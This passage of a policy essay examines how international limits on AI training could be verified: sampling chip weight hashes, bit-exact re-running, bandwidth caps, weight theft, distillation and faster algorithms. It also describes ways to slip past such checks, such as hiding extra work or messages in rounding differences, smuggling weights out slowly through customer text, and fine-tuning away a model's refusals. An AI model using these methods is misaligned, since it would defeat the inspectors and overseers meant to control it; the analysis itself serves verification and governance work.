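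Inspectors later pick chips at random and read their hashes. For each hash, the owner has to produce a transcript of a training run that would have led to the hashed weights. Repeating the whole run would take as much computation as the original, so the inspectors recompute parts of it and compare the results with the stored weights. Shavit considers it plausible that nobody could invent a false transcript that matches the weights, but treats reliably detecting fakes as an unsolved problem.

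The number of chips to inspect follows from a version of the IAEA's sampling problem. In simplified form, Shavit's formula is

n = ln(1 − p) ÷ ln(1 − q × (1 − e^(−ft)))

where p is the desired chance of detection, q is the share of chips that took part in the forbidden run, f is the number of snapshots per chip per day and t is the number of days. With a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of chips will have at least one after a month. If 3,200 of an owner's 100,000 chips were training a model to 10²⁵ FLOP, inspectors would have a 90% chance of catching one by checking 75. If only 320 were training, they would have to check about 760.

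Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the IAEA had in 2021, could detect training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP anywhere in the world. He assumed that the world's AI chips were equivalent to 30 million H100s, not far below the current estimate of 37 million given earlier. Detecting runs of 10²⁴ FLOP would need about 2,300 inspectors. Both figures apply only to runs that reach at least twice the threshold, because a snapshot taken before a run crosses the threshold does not prove a violation.

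Inspectors who re-run a chip's work may not get exactly the same result, because chips round after each addition and the order of the additions affects the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. But 4 + 4 is 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010. AI chips split long sums in ways that depend on the type of chip, the software and the number of requests they handle together. If inspectors accept approximate matches, an owner could hide messages or extra work in the differences.

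Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that inference on Nvidia chips gave bit-for-bit identical results when all these conditions were the same. The exceptions were some routines for compressed models, which add numbers in whatever order they arrive. Most of these conditions rarely change. The number of simultaneous requests does change, but recording it takes only one extra number per step. Cankaya also wrote software that reproduced the results of four types of Nvidia chip on an ordinary processor, so inspectors might not need the owner's hardware. The experiments covered inference but not training, which is further complicated because many chips have to combine their results.

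Other proposals rely on different records. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes hashing and timestamping all traffic entering and leaving a data centre. The owner would later have to show that the declared work matches that traffic. Scher and Thiergart describe a registry of what each chip did each hour.

| Proposal | What the record contains | What inspectors recompute | What they have to assume |
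|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Hashes of weights from random moments, and training transcripts | Parts of a training run | They know of every chip, and its firmware is genuine |
| *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* | Hashes and times of all outside traffic | Declared work that matches the traffic | The recording devices cover every connection |
| Cankaya | Inputs, outputs, hardware, software and number of requests | Inference, bit for bit | The software adds numbers in a fixed order |
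| Scher and Thiergart | The jobs each chip did, and for how long | A sample of the jobs | Both sides trust the data centre that repeats them |

A registry lets inspectors calculate how much chip time is left for a violation. Ten thousand H100s provide 900,000 chip-days in 90 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 29,000 chip-days. To rule out such a run, inspectors would have to account for about 97% of the chips' time, or 99.7% at a site with 100,000 chips. They would also have to show that the declared jobs filled the hours assigned to them, since hidden work can share a chip with declared work.

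Inspectors would also have trouble verifying chips used for work other than AI. Chips that run climate simulations have no model weights to record, and Shavit found no simple way for firmware to distinguish such work from training. He would exempt some chips from logging at first, so inspectors could not tell what those chips had done.

### Controls on the chip and its cables

A chip could also certify its own work. Some chips have a protected mode, called a trusted execution environment, that runs only approved code and signs a statement about that code. In principle, the statement could confirm that a training run stayed under a threshold. Ansari, citing earlier work, writes that the versions on AI chips do not yet work for jobs that use several chips, which rules out large training runs. Shavit adds that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, although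 most such attacks leave damage that an inspector could find.

In 2024 Scher and Thiergart suggested adding a secure processor to existing chips, inside an enclosure that would destroy the chip if anyone tampered with it. They thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years. In late 2026 Kimpson and colleagues wrote that tamper-resistant monitoring of this kind did not yet exist.

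Inspectors could instead limit the speed of connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow connection to everything else, which could carry text but not the weight changes that sites exchange in training. Inspectors would not need access to the owner's code. However, training over slow connections has improved since they wrote. Each participant in training Covenant-72B uploaded roughly 2 gigabytes every 20 minutes, or 1.6 megabytes a second. If 128 chips generated 100,000 tokens a second at four bytes each, their text would take up 0.4 megabytes a second. A limit that allowed this text but prevented such training would therefore have to fall between 0.4 and 1.6 megabytes a second, a factor of four.

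### Runs that resemble permitted work

Reinforcement learning consists largely of inference. To improve a model at mathematics, for example, developers have it write many solutions to each problem, check the answers with a program, and adjust the weights to make successful solutions more likely. Writing the solutions is inference, and developers can assign it to separate chips that never update a weight. A classifier would correctly label those chips as doing inference, even though they are part of a training run. A limit on the chips' outside connections would not prevent this either, because the solutions are text and take little bandwidth to send.

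Suppose a site uses 10,000 chips for reinforcement learning, with 9,000 writing solutions and 1,000 training the model on them. Only those 1,000 would produce the training rhythm. In simulations, Kimpson and colleagues detected training that made up as little as a fifth of the load, but they did not test a share as low as a tenth. Gargiulo and Kulp recorded several kinds of training, but not reinforcement learning. Scher and Thiergart focused on a model's initial training and accepted that agreements may later have to cover inference too.

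Records would help more than power readings here, because inspectors could use them to trace solutions from the chips that generated them to the chips used to train a model on them. But an owner can also save ordinary answers to customers and train a model on them months later. The calculation that produced those answers would have been no different from permitted work.

Fine-tuning is hard to detect because it takes so little computation. Ten thousand H100s would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²³ FLOP for further training in seven hours. Against the strongest disguise in the simulations, the tracker flagged 44% of runs within an hour and 75% within six. If these rates applied to fine-tuning, about a quarter of disguised runs of that size would finish undetected. An agreement might also permit small amounts of fine-tuning, and the tracker would detect its rhythm without measuring how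 much computation it used.

A permitted training run and a forbidden one can also be physically identical. Shavit notes that training a model for social benefit takes the same hardware as training one for crime, and that the two differ at most in code and data. With a training transcript, inspectors could check whether the data included programs for breaking into computers, or test what the finished model can do. They still could not tell what the owner intended to use the model for, because a model that finds software flaws for a company to fix will also find them for an attacker.

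### What closer inspection reveals

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) applies to AI an argument by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman about why arms control is so rare. A state needs to see enough of a rival's activities to judge whether the rival is complying, but that access can reveal weaknesses the state could exploit in a later war. If the access one side needs would expose too much of the other, they may not reach an agreement even when both would prefer one.

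Daley's historical example is the 1963 attempt to ban all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory. The Soviet Union offered three, partly because inspectors could also be spies. The two governments did not resolve this and other disagreements, and the treaty they signed that year did not ban underground tests. Daley sees both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty each government could accept.

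For AI, the methods that tell inspectors more also expose more confidential information. A slow meter on a building shows little beyond the size and regularity of its power use, but a fast probe beside a chip may reveal trade secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite experiments in which attackers used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of models, and another that reconstructed users' text. Re-running work exposes the most, because someone has to process the actual data and weights. Shavit's hashes would let inspectors confirm which files an owner used without seeing them, but checking what the files contain requires further safeguards.

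Daley argues that better technology may not resolve this conflict. AI tools that find more violations in a set of records can also extract more secrets from it, and opponents of an agreement can use any remaining doubt to demand more access. He therefore considers a modest bargain in which the United States and China would declare large training runs in advance and a joint body would check selected records. Even this bargain would appeal to both countries only if neither expected a short lead in AI to become permanent.

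The strongest checks require a great deal of trust. Scher and Thiergart would use a data centre to repeat declared work, and it would need the weights and data for every job. If the United States and China both relied on it, it would hold copies of some of their most valuable models, and each government would have to be confident that the other could not take its models.

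## Model weights can be copied without loss

Copying a model from a data centre leaves the original unchanged. Most versions of the comparison treat the trained model as the equivalent of enriched uranium, and the comparison is weakest on this point. Sastry and colleagues call trained models "non-rivalrous" goods, meaning that one person's use does not reduce what is available to anyone else.

If a thief takes 3 kg of plutonium from a plant whose books show 120 kg, 117 kg is left. If a thief copies one of the four stored copies of a model's weights listed in a developer's books, the developer still has four, so the count matches the books. Examining the files wouldn't reveal the theft either. A hash can show that a file was altered, but copying a file doesn't alter it. Inspectors also couldn't easily keep count of every copy, because each group of chips that runs a model loads its own copy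 into memory, and staff make others for backups and experiments.

A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second can send that in about 13 minutes. The file also fits on a pocket-sized drive or a memory card the size of a fingernail. A radiation detector would not detect either one.

Police who recover a stolen drive holding model weights can't know whether the thief copied them first, whereas recovering all of a batch of stolen uranium ends the danger from it.

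A state that obtains finished weights can also skip the training run that a compute threshold is meant to catch. It might download published weights, steal unpublished ones, or train its own model on another model's answers.

### Weights that anyone can download

Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to use. Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled the open-weight model Kimi K3 on 17 July 2026. Shen (2026), in *Why China’s open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety*, gives its size as 2.8 trillion weights. Within three days Moonshot ran short of computing capacity and stopped accepting new subscribers, according to Krywko (2026), in *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. Moonshot still planned to publish the weights by 27 July, so that other organisations could run and modify the model on their own chips.

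Inspectors would easily notice a release like this because the developer announces it. But the developer cannot take the model back, and people who download it can share it without telling anyone. A future agreement could forbid new releases, but it could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far open-weight models trail closed ones, whose developers keep the weights private. For each open-weight model, he looked for the first day a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on a combined index of tests. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, with a score of 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude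 Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published K3.1 Pro's weights on 4 November, and it has grown by a day every day since. Epoch AI, using a different index, found an average gap of four months since January 2026.

The choice of tests matters more. Across 17 tests, *How far behind are open models?* found that open models trailed closed ones by four to six months when the questions were public, but by eight to ten months when they were private. Developers can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so the private tests are probably a better guide. Raschka also notes that closed developers may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models.

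If downloadable models remain three to ten months behind the best public models, anyone will be able to download a model as good as today's best at some point between March and October 2027. Protecting closed weights from theft would therefore delay access to such models by less than a year, unless an agreement also stopped developers from publishing the weights of new models.

### What the Fireworks breach showed about theft

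Fireworks AI, an American company that runs and trains models for more than 10,000 customers, suffered two related break-ins in October 2026. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reported that the stolen material included "incomplete models" belonging to a limited number of customers. The dates below come from that article, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), Greig's *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (2026), and an account by Notion, a customer, titled *Fireworks AI incident* (2026).

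| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 October | Fireworks discovers that someone has used its internal credentials |
| 9 October | Its first public notice reports no sign that model data leaked |
| 23–24 October | Intruders get in again through an outside cloud provider and reach Fireworks' development machines |
| 2 November | Fireworks tells Notion that intruders accessed a small set of data |
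| 4 November | Notion deletes all its data at Fireworks |
| 6 November | Fireworks tells Notion that the intruders may have accessed its customers' data |
| 9 November | Fireworks announces that the stolen data included unfinished models |

Thirty-four days after discovering the first break-in, Fireworks announced that weights were among the stolen data. That delay is close to the IAEA's one-month goal for detecting a diversion of plutonium. But a plutonium thief would still need days or weeks to make bomb parts, while someone with finished weights can run them the same day. Notion's deletion also came too late to affect any copy the intruders already had.

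According to 杨, the intruders were criminals who wanted access keys, not weights, so they could resell other people's computing. A state that wanted one particular model would probably try harder to avoid notice.

None of the stolen files is known to be a leading closed model, but the companies that make those models have weaknesses too. In September 2026 researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI used Anthropic's Claude in a security test to break into OpenAI, where they reached private code but not weights, as International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported. In December *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), from the Israeli news site ynet, described security assessments that found neither OpenAI nor Anthropic well enough protected against sophisticated state-backed attacks. Better protection could cost both companies heavily.

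In the best-known leak of model weights, someone posted Meta's LLaMA model on an internet forum in early 2023, about a week after Meta gave approved researchers access to it. Outsiders learned of this leak because of the post, but they would have no such clue if a thief used a model only in private. The small number of known thefts is therefore poor evidence of how many have occurred.

### Training on another model's answers

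A developer can also acquire some of a stronger model's abilities without having its weights. In distillation, the developer sends the stronger model many questions, saves the answers, and trains its own model to give similar ones. If the stronger model writes out its reasoning, the developer can train on that too.

The NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American models on a large scale. It alleges that they have extracted billions of tokens in millions of exchanges since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The companies allegedly used resellers called "transfer stations" to get around regional restrictions, and switched automatically to another route when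 one was blocked.

The agencies' warning came almost two years after the earliest campaigns it describes. OpenAI had already said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation by DeepSeek. The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. By Raschka's dates, Fable 5 was available by about 9 June 2026, 38 days before Moonshot unveiled K3. If Moonshot had no earlier access, it must have collected the data and trained on them in less than six weeks.

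Some of the dates in the warning are inconsistent. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek first published R1 in January. DeepSeek has since updated both R1 and V3, which might explain part of the mismatch. The agencies may be right that DeepSeek ran a distillation campaign, but their list can't be an exact record of the models used to train the original R1.

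Moonshot says that K3's improvement came from its own innovations in model design and training. 佘 (2026) defends the company in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, pointing out that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 even after Anthropic had strengthened its defences against distillation. This counts against the claim that Chinese developers depend entirely on distillation. It is weaker evidence that Moonshot did no distillation, because the company could have used answers it had already saved or bought them from someone else. Moonshot's own innovations and distillation could also both have contributed.

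Developers can look for distillation in their own customer records. The agencies recommend watching for new accounts that immediately reach their usage limits and for subscriptions with unusually heavy use. They also suggest subtly altering the answers sent to suspects to make the data less valuable. A campaign may be spread over many providers, so each company might see only a small part of it unless they share information.

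These methods fail if the data come from someone else's legitimate use, because the original customer would have had an ordinary reason for every question. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, judged that developers might stop direct extraction fairly easily but would find it much harder to catch purchases of other people's conversations.

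This training can take little compute. Suppose a developer collects 10 billion tokens of answers from a stronger model and uses them to further train an existing 70-billion-weight model. By the rule of six FLOP per weight per token, this takes 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than half the amount at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would start monitoring. Sixteen H100s could finish the training in about eight days. *Keep the Future Human* proposes a counting rule that would add the compute used to train the stronger model, but inspectors could apply it only if they knew where the answers came from.

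### What a seal could protect

RAND, an American research institute, proposed the most widely cited scale for the security of weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels, each by the kind of attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 |
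| 3 | A criminal group or an insider | Up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state, in a routine operation | Up to $10 million |
| 5 | A leading state, in a top-priority operation | Up to $1 billion |

The attackers in ynet's report belong in the last two rows. To stop them, a developer would have to keep weights on fewer machines and give fewer people access, which would slow its research. Scher and Thiergart suggest that very strong security, combined with strict export controls on chips, might let the United States regulate advanced AI for a while without an international agreement.

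The RAND levels assume that the owner wants to prevent the weights from leaving its systems. Under an agreement, inspectors would also have to consider an owner who wants to smuggle them out. A government can order its own staff to make a copy for a hidden data centre, and no security system that the staff control will prevent this.

Inspectors would therefore want their own seal on the weights, like those on plutonium containers. This could work for a model in storage, if inspectors encrypted the weights and locked the key in a sealed safe. It would not work for a model in use, because the chips have to read the weights for every token they produce, so a seal that registered each reading would be triggered constantly.

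The alternative, which Scher and Thiergart consider promising, is to prevent weights from leaving a data centre and then monitor that data centre closely. Inspectors would have to guard against weights being carried out on pocket-sized drives, make all outgoing data pass through connections they control, and limit how much data could leave.

A limit on outgoing data works less well the more text a site normally sends. At the rate assumed earlier, 128 chips produce about 0.4 megabytes of text a second. If inspectors set the limit there, a thief using the whole connection would need 29 days to send a terabyte, and customers would notice that they were getting no answers. But 10,000 chips would produce about 31 megabytes a second. A thief who spread the terabyte over 90 days would add only 0.13 megabytes a second, or 0.4% of normal traffic. The theft would be like skimming a little plutonium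 from every container, and an ordinary change in customer demand would hide it.

Inspectors could also examine what the traffic contains. Encrypted data would look suspicious among plain-language answers, but a thief could hide the weights in small variations in the wording. To detect this, inspectors would have to re-run a sample of the prompts and check that the new answers exactly match the originals, which would require access to both the prompts and the model.

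Access logs are of limited use. They record which account opened a file, so they help when that account had no reason to open it. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) reports that at Uber, another Fireworks customer, an intruder used valid credentials to read driver's licence data without triggering the company's alerts. Logs are also no use against an owner who can edit them.

A copied model may be easier to recognise once someone offers it to the public. The original developer can give both models the same prompts and compare the probabilities they assign to every possible next word. An unaltered copy would produce almost identical probabilities, though further training would gradually make them differ.

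Distillation, which trains one model on another's answers, leaves fainter signs. The trained model may repeat the other model's odd phrases or give the other model's name as its own, but a model can also learn these habits from chat transcripts on the web. If a government uses a copied model only in secret, outsiders cannot test it.

### How much hardware a stolen model needs

Supporters of chip controls can reply that weights are useless without chips, and nuclear history gives this reply some support. In a 1960s experiment at an American weapons laboratory, three young physicists with no weapons experience designed a credible bomb from public information. Libya bought plans for a warhead from Abdul Qadeer Khan's network, but it had not managed to enrich uranium for one when it gave up its programme in 2003. Iran took nineteen years to get from centrifuge drawings to a complete cascade,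 which also fits Kemp's point that a state has to be able to manage research and development.

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley attributed the difficulties of past biological weapons programmes partly to tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn by practice and can't fully write down.

Model weights are easier to use than a bomb design. Training has already put the model's skills into the file, so running it takes ordinary software and competent engineers rather than years of practice. Companies all over the world own or rent the AI chips needed to run a model, while very few organisations have the highly enriched uranium needed for a bomb.

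Running a model requires enough memory to hold its weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives K3.1 Pro's size as 3 trillion weights, which take up three terabytes at one byte each. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone fill 38 chips. Five standard eight-chip servers would hold them, with a little memory left for the data the model produces as it runs. The servers would use about 51 kilowatts and fit in part of a shipping container. If the user rounded each weight to half a byte, the model would lose some quality, but three servers would be enough.

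The draft treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities does not account for memory, because that unit measures only calculating speed. Nvidia's H200 is about as fast as the H100 but has more memory, 141 gigabytes, so 16 of them have almost 2.3 terabytes, enough to hold K3.1 Pro at half a byte per weight.

Some models can run without AI chips. The label on Raschka's link to Ergo indicates about a trillion weights, of which the model uses 55 billion for each token. At one byte each, the weights would all fit in an ordinary server with slightly more than a terabyte of memory. If the server read 500 gigabytes a second from memory, it could produce at most nine tokens a second. That is too slow to serve many customers but fast enough for one patient user. A registry of AI chips would not include the server.

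Running a model at scale takes far more chips. Suppose each group of 40 H100s can handle 100 conversations or tasks with K3.1 Pro at once. The true number could be several times higher or lower, depending mainly on how long the conversations are.

| Tasks at once | Groups of servers | H100s | Power before cooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 100 | 1 | 40 | 0.05 MW |
| 1,000 | 10 | 400 | 0.5 MW |
| 10,000 | 100 | 4,000 | 5 MW |
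| 100,000 | 1,000 | 40,000 | 51 MW |

Moonshot's shortage of capacity shows that the weights alone don't let a company serve everyone who wants to use a model. A government would also need many chips to read an entire population's messages, or to replace a large part of its workforce with AI. Accounting for chips therefore remains a check on such uses, however many copies of the weights exist. But running 10,000 tasks at once might be enough for a serious secret research programme, and would take a data centre of only about 5 megawatts, before cooling, which is smaller than satellites can reliably find.

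Other dangers require only what is listed in the first row of the table. A small group could use one copy to look for weaknesses in computer systems or to get help with a biological weapon. The group could also train the model further so that it no longer refused such requests. The developer would not see the requests or be able to cut off the group's access.

Attacks on software are the best-documented example. Developers often publish the code that fixes a security flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* summarises an October 2026 study in which GLM 5.3, an open-weight model, turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for roughly $1,000 each. A victim would only have to click once. Forty H100s can run even the much larger K3.1 Pro, and they are about a millionth of the world's stock.

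## Better algorithms leave nothing to inspect

Model weights fill a drive, but an algorithmic improvement may take up only a page of notes or a sentence that one researcher says to another. Such an improvement is a change in the model's design, training procedure or choice of data that gets the same performance from fewer FLOP. If the old method needs 10²⁴ FLOP and the new one needs half as many, the gain is a factor of two.

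One of the best-known improvements is a rule for dividing compute between model size and training text. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to use most of it for a larger model and relatively little for more text. Two years later researchers at DeepMind found that the number of weights and the amount of text should grow at the same rate. A developer could adopt the new rule by changing two numbers in a settings file. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the new rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 3.7 at 2023 compute budgets.

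Other improvements take more work to reproduce. In a mixture of experts, the design that Marin uses, only a few parts of the model process each token, which roughly halves the compute. Developers have also become more selective about training text. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compares public datasets from different years. Its 2019 example consists of web pages that Reddit users had recommended. By 2025, dataset makers were searching the whole web and training separate programs to predict which pages would improve a model.

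Using these methods requires code and experience as well as the idea, but no special material. They leave no mark on the chips, which finish the job sooner. A training transcript like the one Shavit proposed would show which settings a developer used, but only for chips that inspectors know about.

### Estimates from 1.6 to 60 times a year

The usual figure for how fast algorithms improve comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared 231 models from 2012 to 2023. According to Tadepalli's *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), they found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% range of 4.5 to 14.3 months. At that rate, it falls by a factor of about 2.7 a year, which people usually round to three.

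In February 2026, Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, by Ho, acknowledged a serious problem with the earlier work. Its formula assumed that all developers had equally good methods at any given time. Parker Whitfill had argued that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

Other analysts pick a level of performance and track the least compute any model needs to reach it. Because there are few models to compare, the results vary widely. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the compute. At that pace, the compute needed would fall by a factor of 5¹², or about 240 million, in a year. Ho treats this result as a fault of the method.

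*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), averaged the trends at many levels of performance. Aaron Scher, the lead author of the draft treaty, works at MIRI. The choice of method can matter as much as the data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) got central estimates of 6×, 10× and 20× per year from three calculations.

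| Source | Basis of the estimate | Yearly fall in compute for the same performance |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and Han | Small, controlled training runs with the methods and data of 2019–2025 | 1.57× (1.49–1.65) |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extended to the budgets of 2023 | 2.1× |
| Tadepalli | Weighted average of four earlier estimates | 2.5× (1.5–7.5) |
| Ho and colleagues (2024) | Statistical comparison of 231 models | 2.7× (1.8–6.3) |
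| Epoch AI (2026) | Ho's judgement after reviewing the evidence | 10× (2–50) |
| MIRI | Least compute used to reach each level of performance | 60× |

These estimates differ in what they measure. Patel and Han trained models from scratch with at most 10¹⁹ FLOP each, and left out the later training in which models learn to reason step by step. Ho's tenfold guess includes that stage, and he cites an estimate that early reasoning models alone brought a tenfold gain on some tests.

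Improvements also overlap, so multiplying their savings overstates the total. In Patel and Han's experiments, six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and six years of better model designs cut it by a factor of 3.7. Together they cut it by a factor of about 15, rather than the 44 that multiplying would give.

Ho finds his own figure of a tenfold efficiency gain each year hard to reconcile with what developers changed. At that rate, DeepSeek-V3, which came out almost six years after GPT-2, would be about a million times as efficient, yet the two models have fairly similar designs. He suspects that much of the gain came from better data, including text written by stronger models, as in distillation.

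The source of the gain matters for a ban, because developers can't teach a smaller model a dangerous ability by copying a stronger model's answers if no one has ever trained a model with that ability. The highest estimates describe how fast developers catch up with existing models, so they may exaggerate how fast a violator could reach an entirely new ability. But some of the studies Ho reviewed tried to exclude distilled models and still found very fast progress.

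### Gains that appear only in large models

Some algorithmic improvements save more compute in larger models. Before 2017, many language models were LSTMs, which read text one token at a time. Transformers, which have since replaced them, process many tokens at once. Gundlach and colleagues trained small versions of both and found that the transformer needed about 8 times less compute to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times less to reach a better one.

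They extended this trend to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, the budget of a typical notable model in 2023, and estimated that the transformer would reduce the compute needed at that scale by a factor of 352. Including the 2022 rule about proportions and a factor of 2.6 for everything else, the total gain since 2012 is about 3,360-fold. At the smallest sizes they tested, all the improvements they could identify gave a combined gain of less than 100-fold. The 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues implies a 22,000-fold gain.

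The extrapolation is very long. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million weights, and the trend for LSTMs extends over about five orders of magnitude in compute. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930 for the same study, apparently from an earlier version. Since the total seems to have changed by about a factor of two between versions, it is only a rough estimate, but the finding that transformers gain more at larger scales is better supported.

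Given this finding, inspectors can't assume that a measured rate of progress applies to a developer whose compute is capped. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts models, each trained with more compute than the last. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but it stays at twice that of an ordinary transformer of the same size. A developer held at 10²⁴ FLOP would already have the transformer's full advantage over the LSTM at that size and would gain nothing more from it in later years.

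If an agreement stopped training runs from growing, algorithmic progress might therefore slow from its threefold yearly rate, but it probably would not stop. Patel and Han compared methods at a fixed budget and still found a gain of 1.57 times a year. Ho notes that models improved in the year before he wrote without much growth in training compute.

### A fixed threshold after four years

Suppose that training a model with some dangerous ability takes 10²⁵ FLOP today, which 3,200 H100s can supply in 90 days. If the compute needed falls threefold a year, it will be 81 times lower after four years, or about 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP. Forty H100s could then do the training in 90 days. The table repeats the calculation for other rates. Its last column uses 16 H100s because the draft treaty would allow that many outside monitored facilities.

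| Yearly fall | FLOP needed after four years | H100s needed then | Time until 16 H100s can do it in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 530 for 90 days | 12 years |
| 3× | 1.2 × 10²³ | 40 for 90 days | 5 years |
| 10× | 10²¹ | 1 for a month | 2.3 years |
| 60× | 8 × 10¹⁷ | 1 for half an hour | 16 months |

A rate of 60 times a year almost certainly could not last that long. But even at the lowest rate, the chips for the run would need only about half a megawatt after four years, far below what satellites can reliably find.

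Negotiators could lower the threshold every year to keep up. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, the draft treaty's ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall to 1.2 × 10²² after four years, which four H100s can reach in 90 days. Reaching the highest proposed ban, 10²⁷ FLOP, in 90 days takes about 320 megawatts. Training an equally capable model in the same time would take only 10 megawatts after a little over three years at that rate, or after 18 months if efficiency grows tenfold a year. More efficient chips would shorten both periods.

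Running a model gets cheaper too. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) tracked the price of reaching a given test score. After limiting the data to open models, to reduce the effect of competition on prices, and adjusting for cheaper hardware, it found that algorithmic efficiency improved about threefold a year. If hardware needs fell at that rate, a model as good as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which now takes about 40 H100s, might run on one or two in three years.

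### Whether compute limits also slow research

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argued that each improvement in efficiency lets more people train a model of a given ability, and also lets the largest developers train better ones. New dangers should therefore appear first at the largest developers, which gives governments some time to prepare before the same abilities spread. In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker argued that the relationship between compute and risk is so uncertain, and changes so fast, that compute thresholds are likely to miss dangerous models.

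Other researchers expect a limit on compute to slow the search for better methods. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of 2 at 10¹⁵ FLOP but by a factor of 1,000 at 10²⁵. A researcher who tried it only in small models would probably discard it. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest ones took a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Gundlach and colleagues also expect that limits on compute, including legal ones, could substantially slow algorithmic progress.

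This argument is persuasive for methods that help only in very large models, but the proposed limits would still allow research on many others. Even the strictest ban, at 10²⁴ FLOP, would allow approved experiments almost 80 times larger than the 2023 compute budget at which the transformer's estimated advantage was already a factor of 352. Experiments on data can be much smaller. Patel and Han's main comparison consisted of 49 training runs of about 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP each, and one H100 could finish all 49 in four and a half days. They needed further runs to tune the settings, and they warn that careful filtering may matter less in large models, which can learn from worse text.

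A violator with a small hidden site needs only methods that work at the scale it can run, and it can test them there. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that progress among the most advanced models came mainly from more compute, while technical progress had its largest effects on less advanced models. It also found that developers keep part of their efficiency gains to themselves, so a violator might not get the best methods immediately.

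### When AI systems do the research

Until recently, only people could find algorithmic improvements. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) measured how much of the company's research its AI agents could do. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They were good at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models.

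Scher and Thiergart had warned that automation could make the compute needed fall even faster. Whether the process could sustain itself depends on whether methods improve fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ones. In Tadepalli's model, progress slows unless each doubling of the total research to date more than doubles the research a chip can do, or developers add more chips or people.

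His central estimate is 1.07 doublings, barely enough, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52. The share of research tasks that AI does must also grow fast enough. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, a figure he says is not a probability. His model leaves out the compute that experiments use, which could be one of the main limits on progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) suggests that AI researchers might get around this limit by predicting large-scale results from small experiments or by making experiments use less compute.

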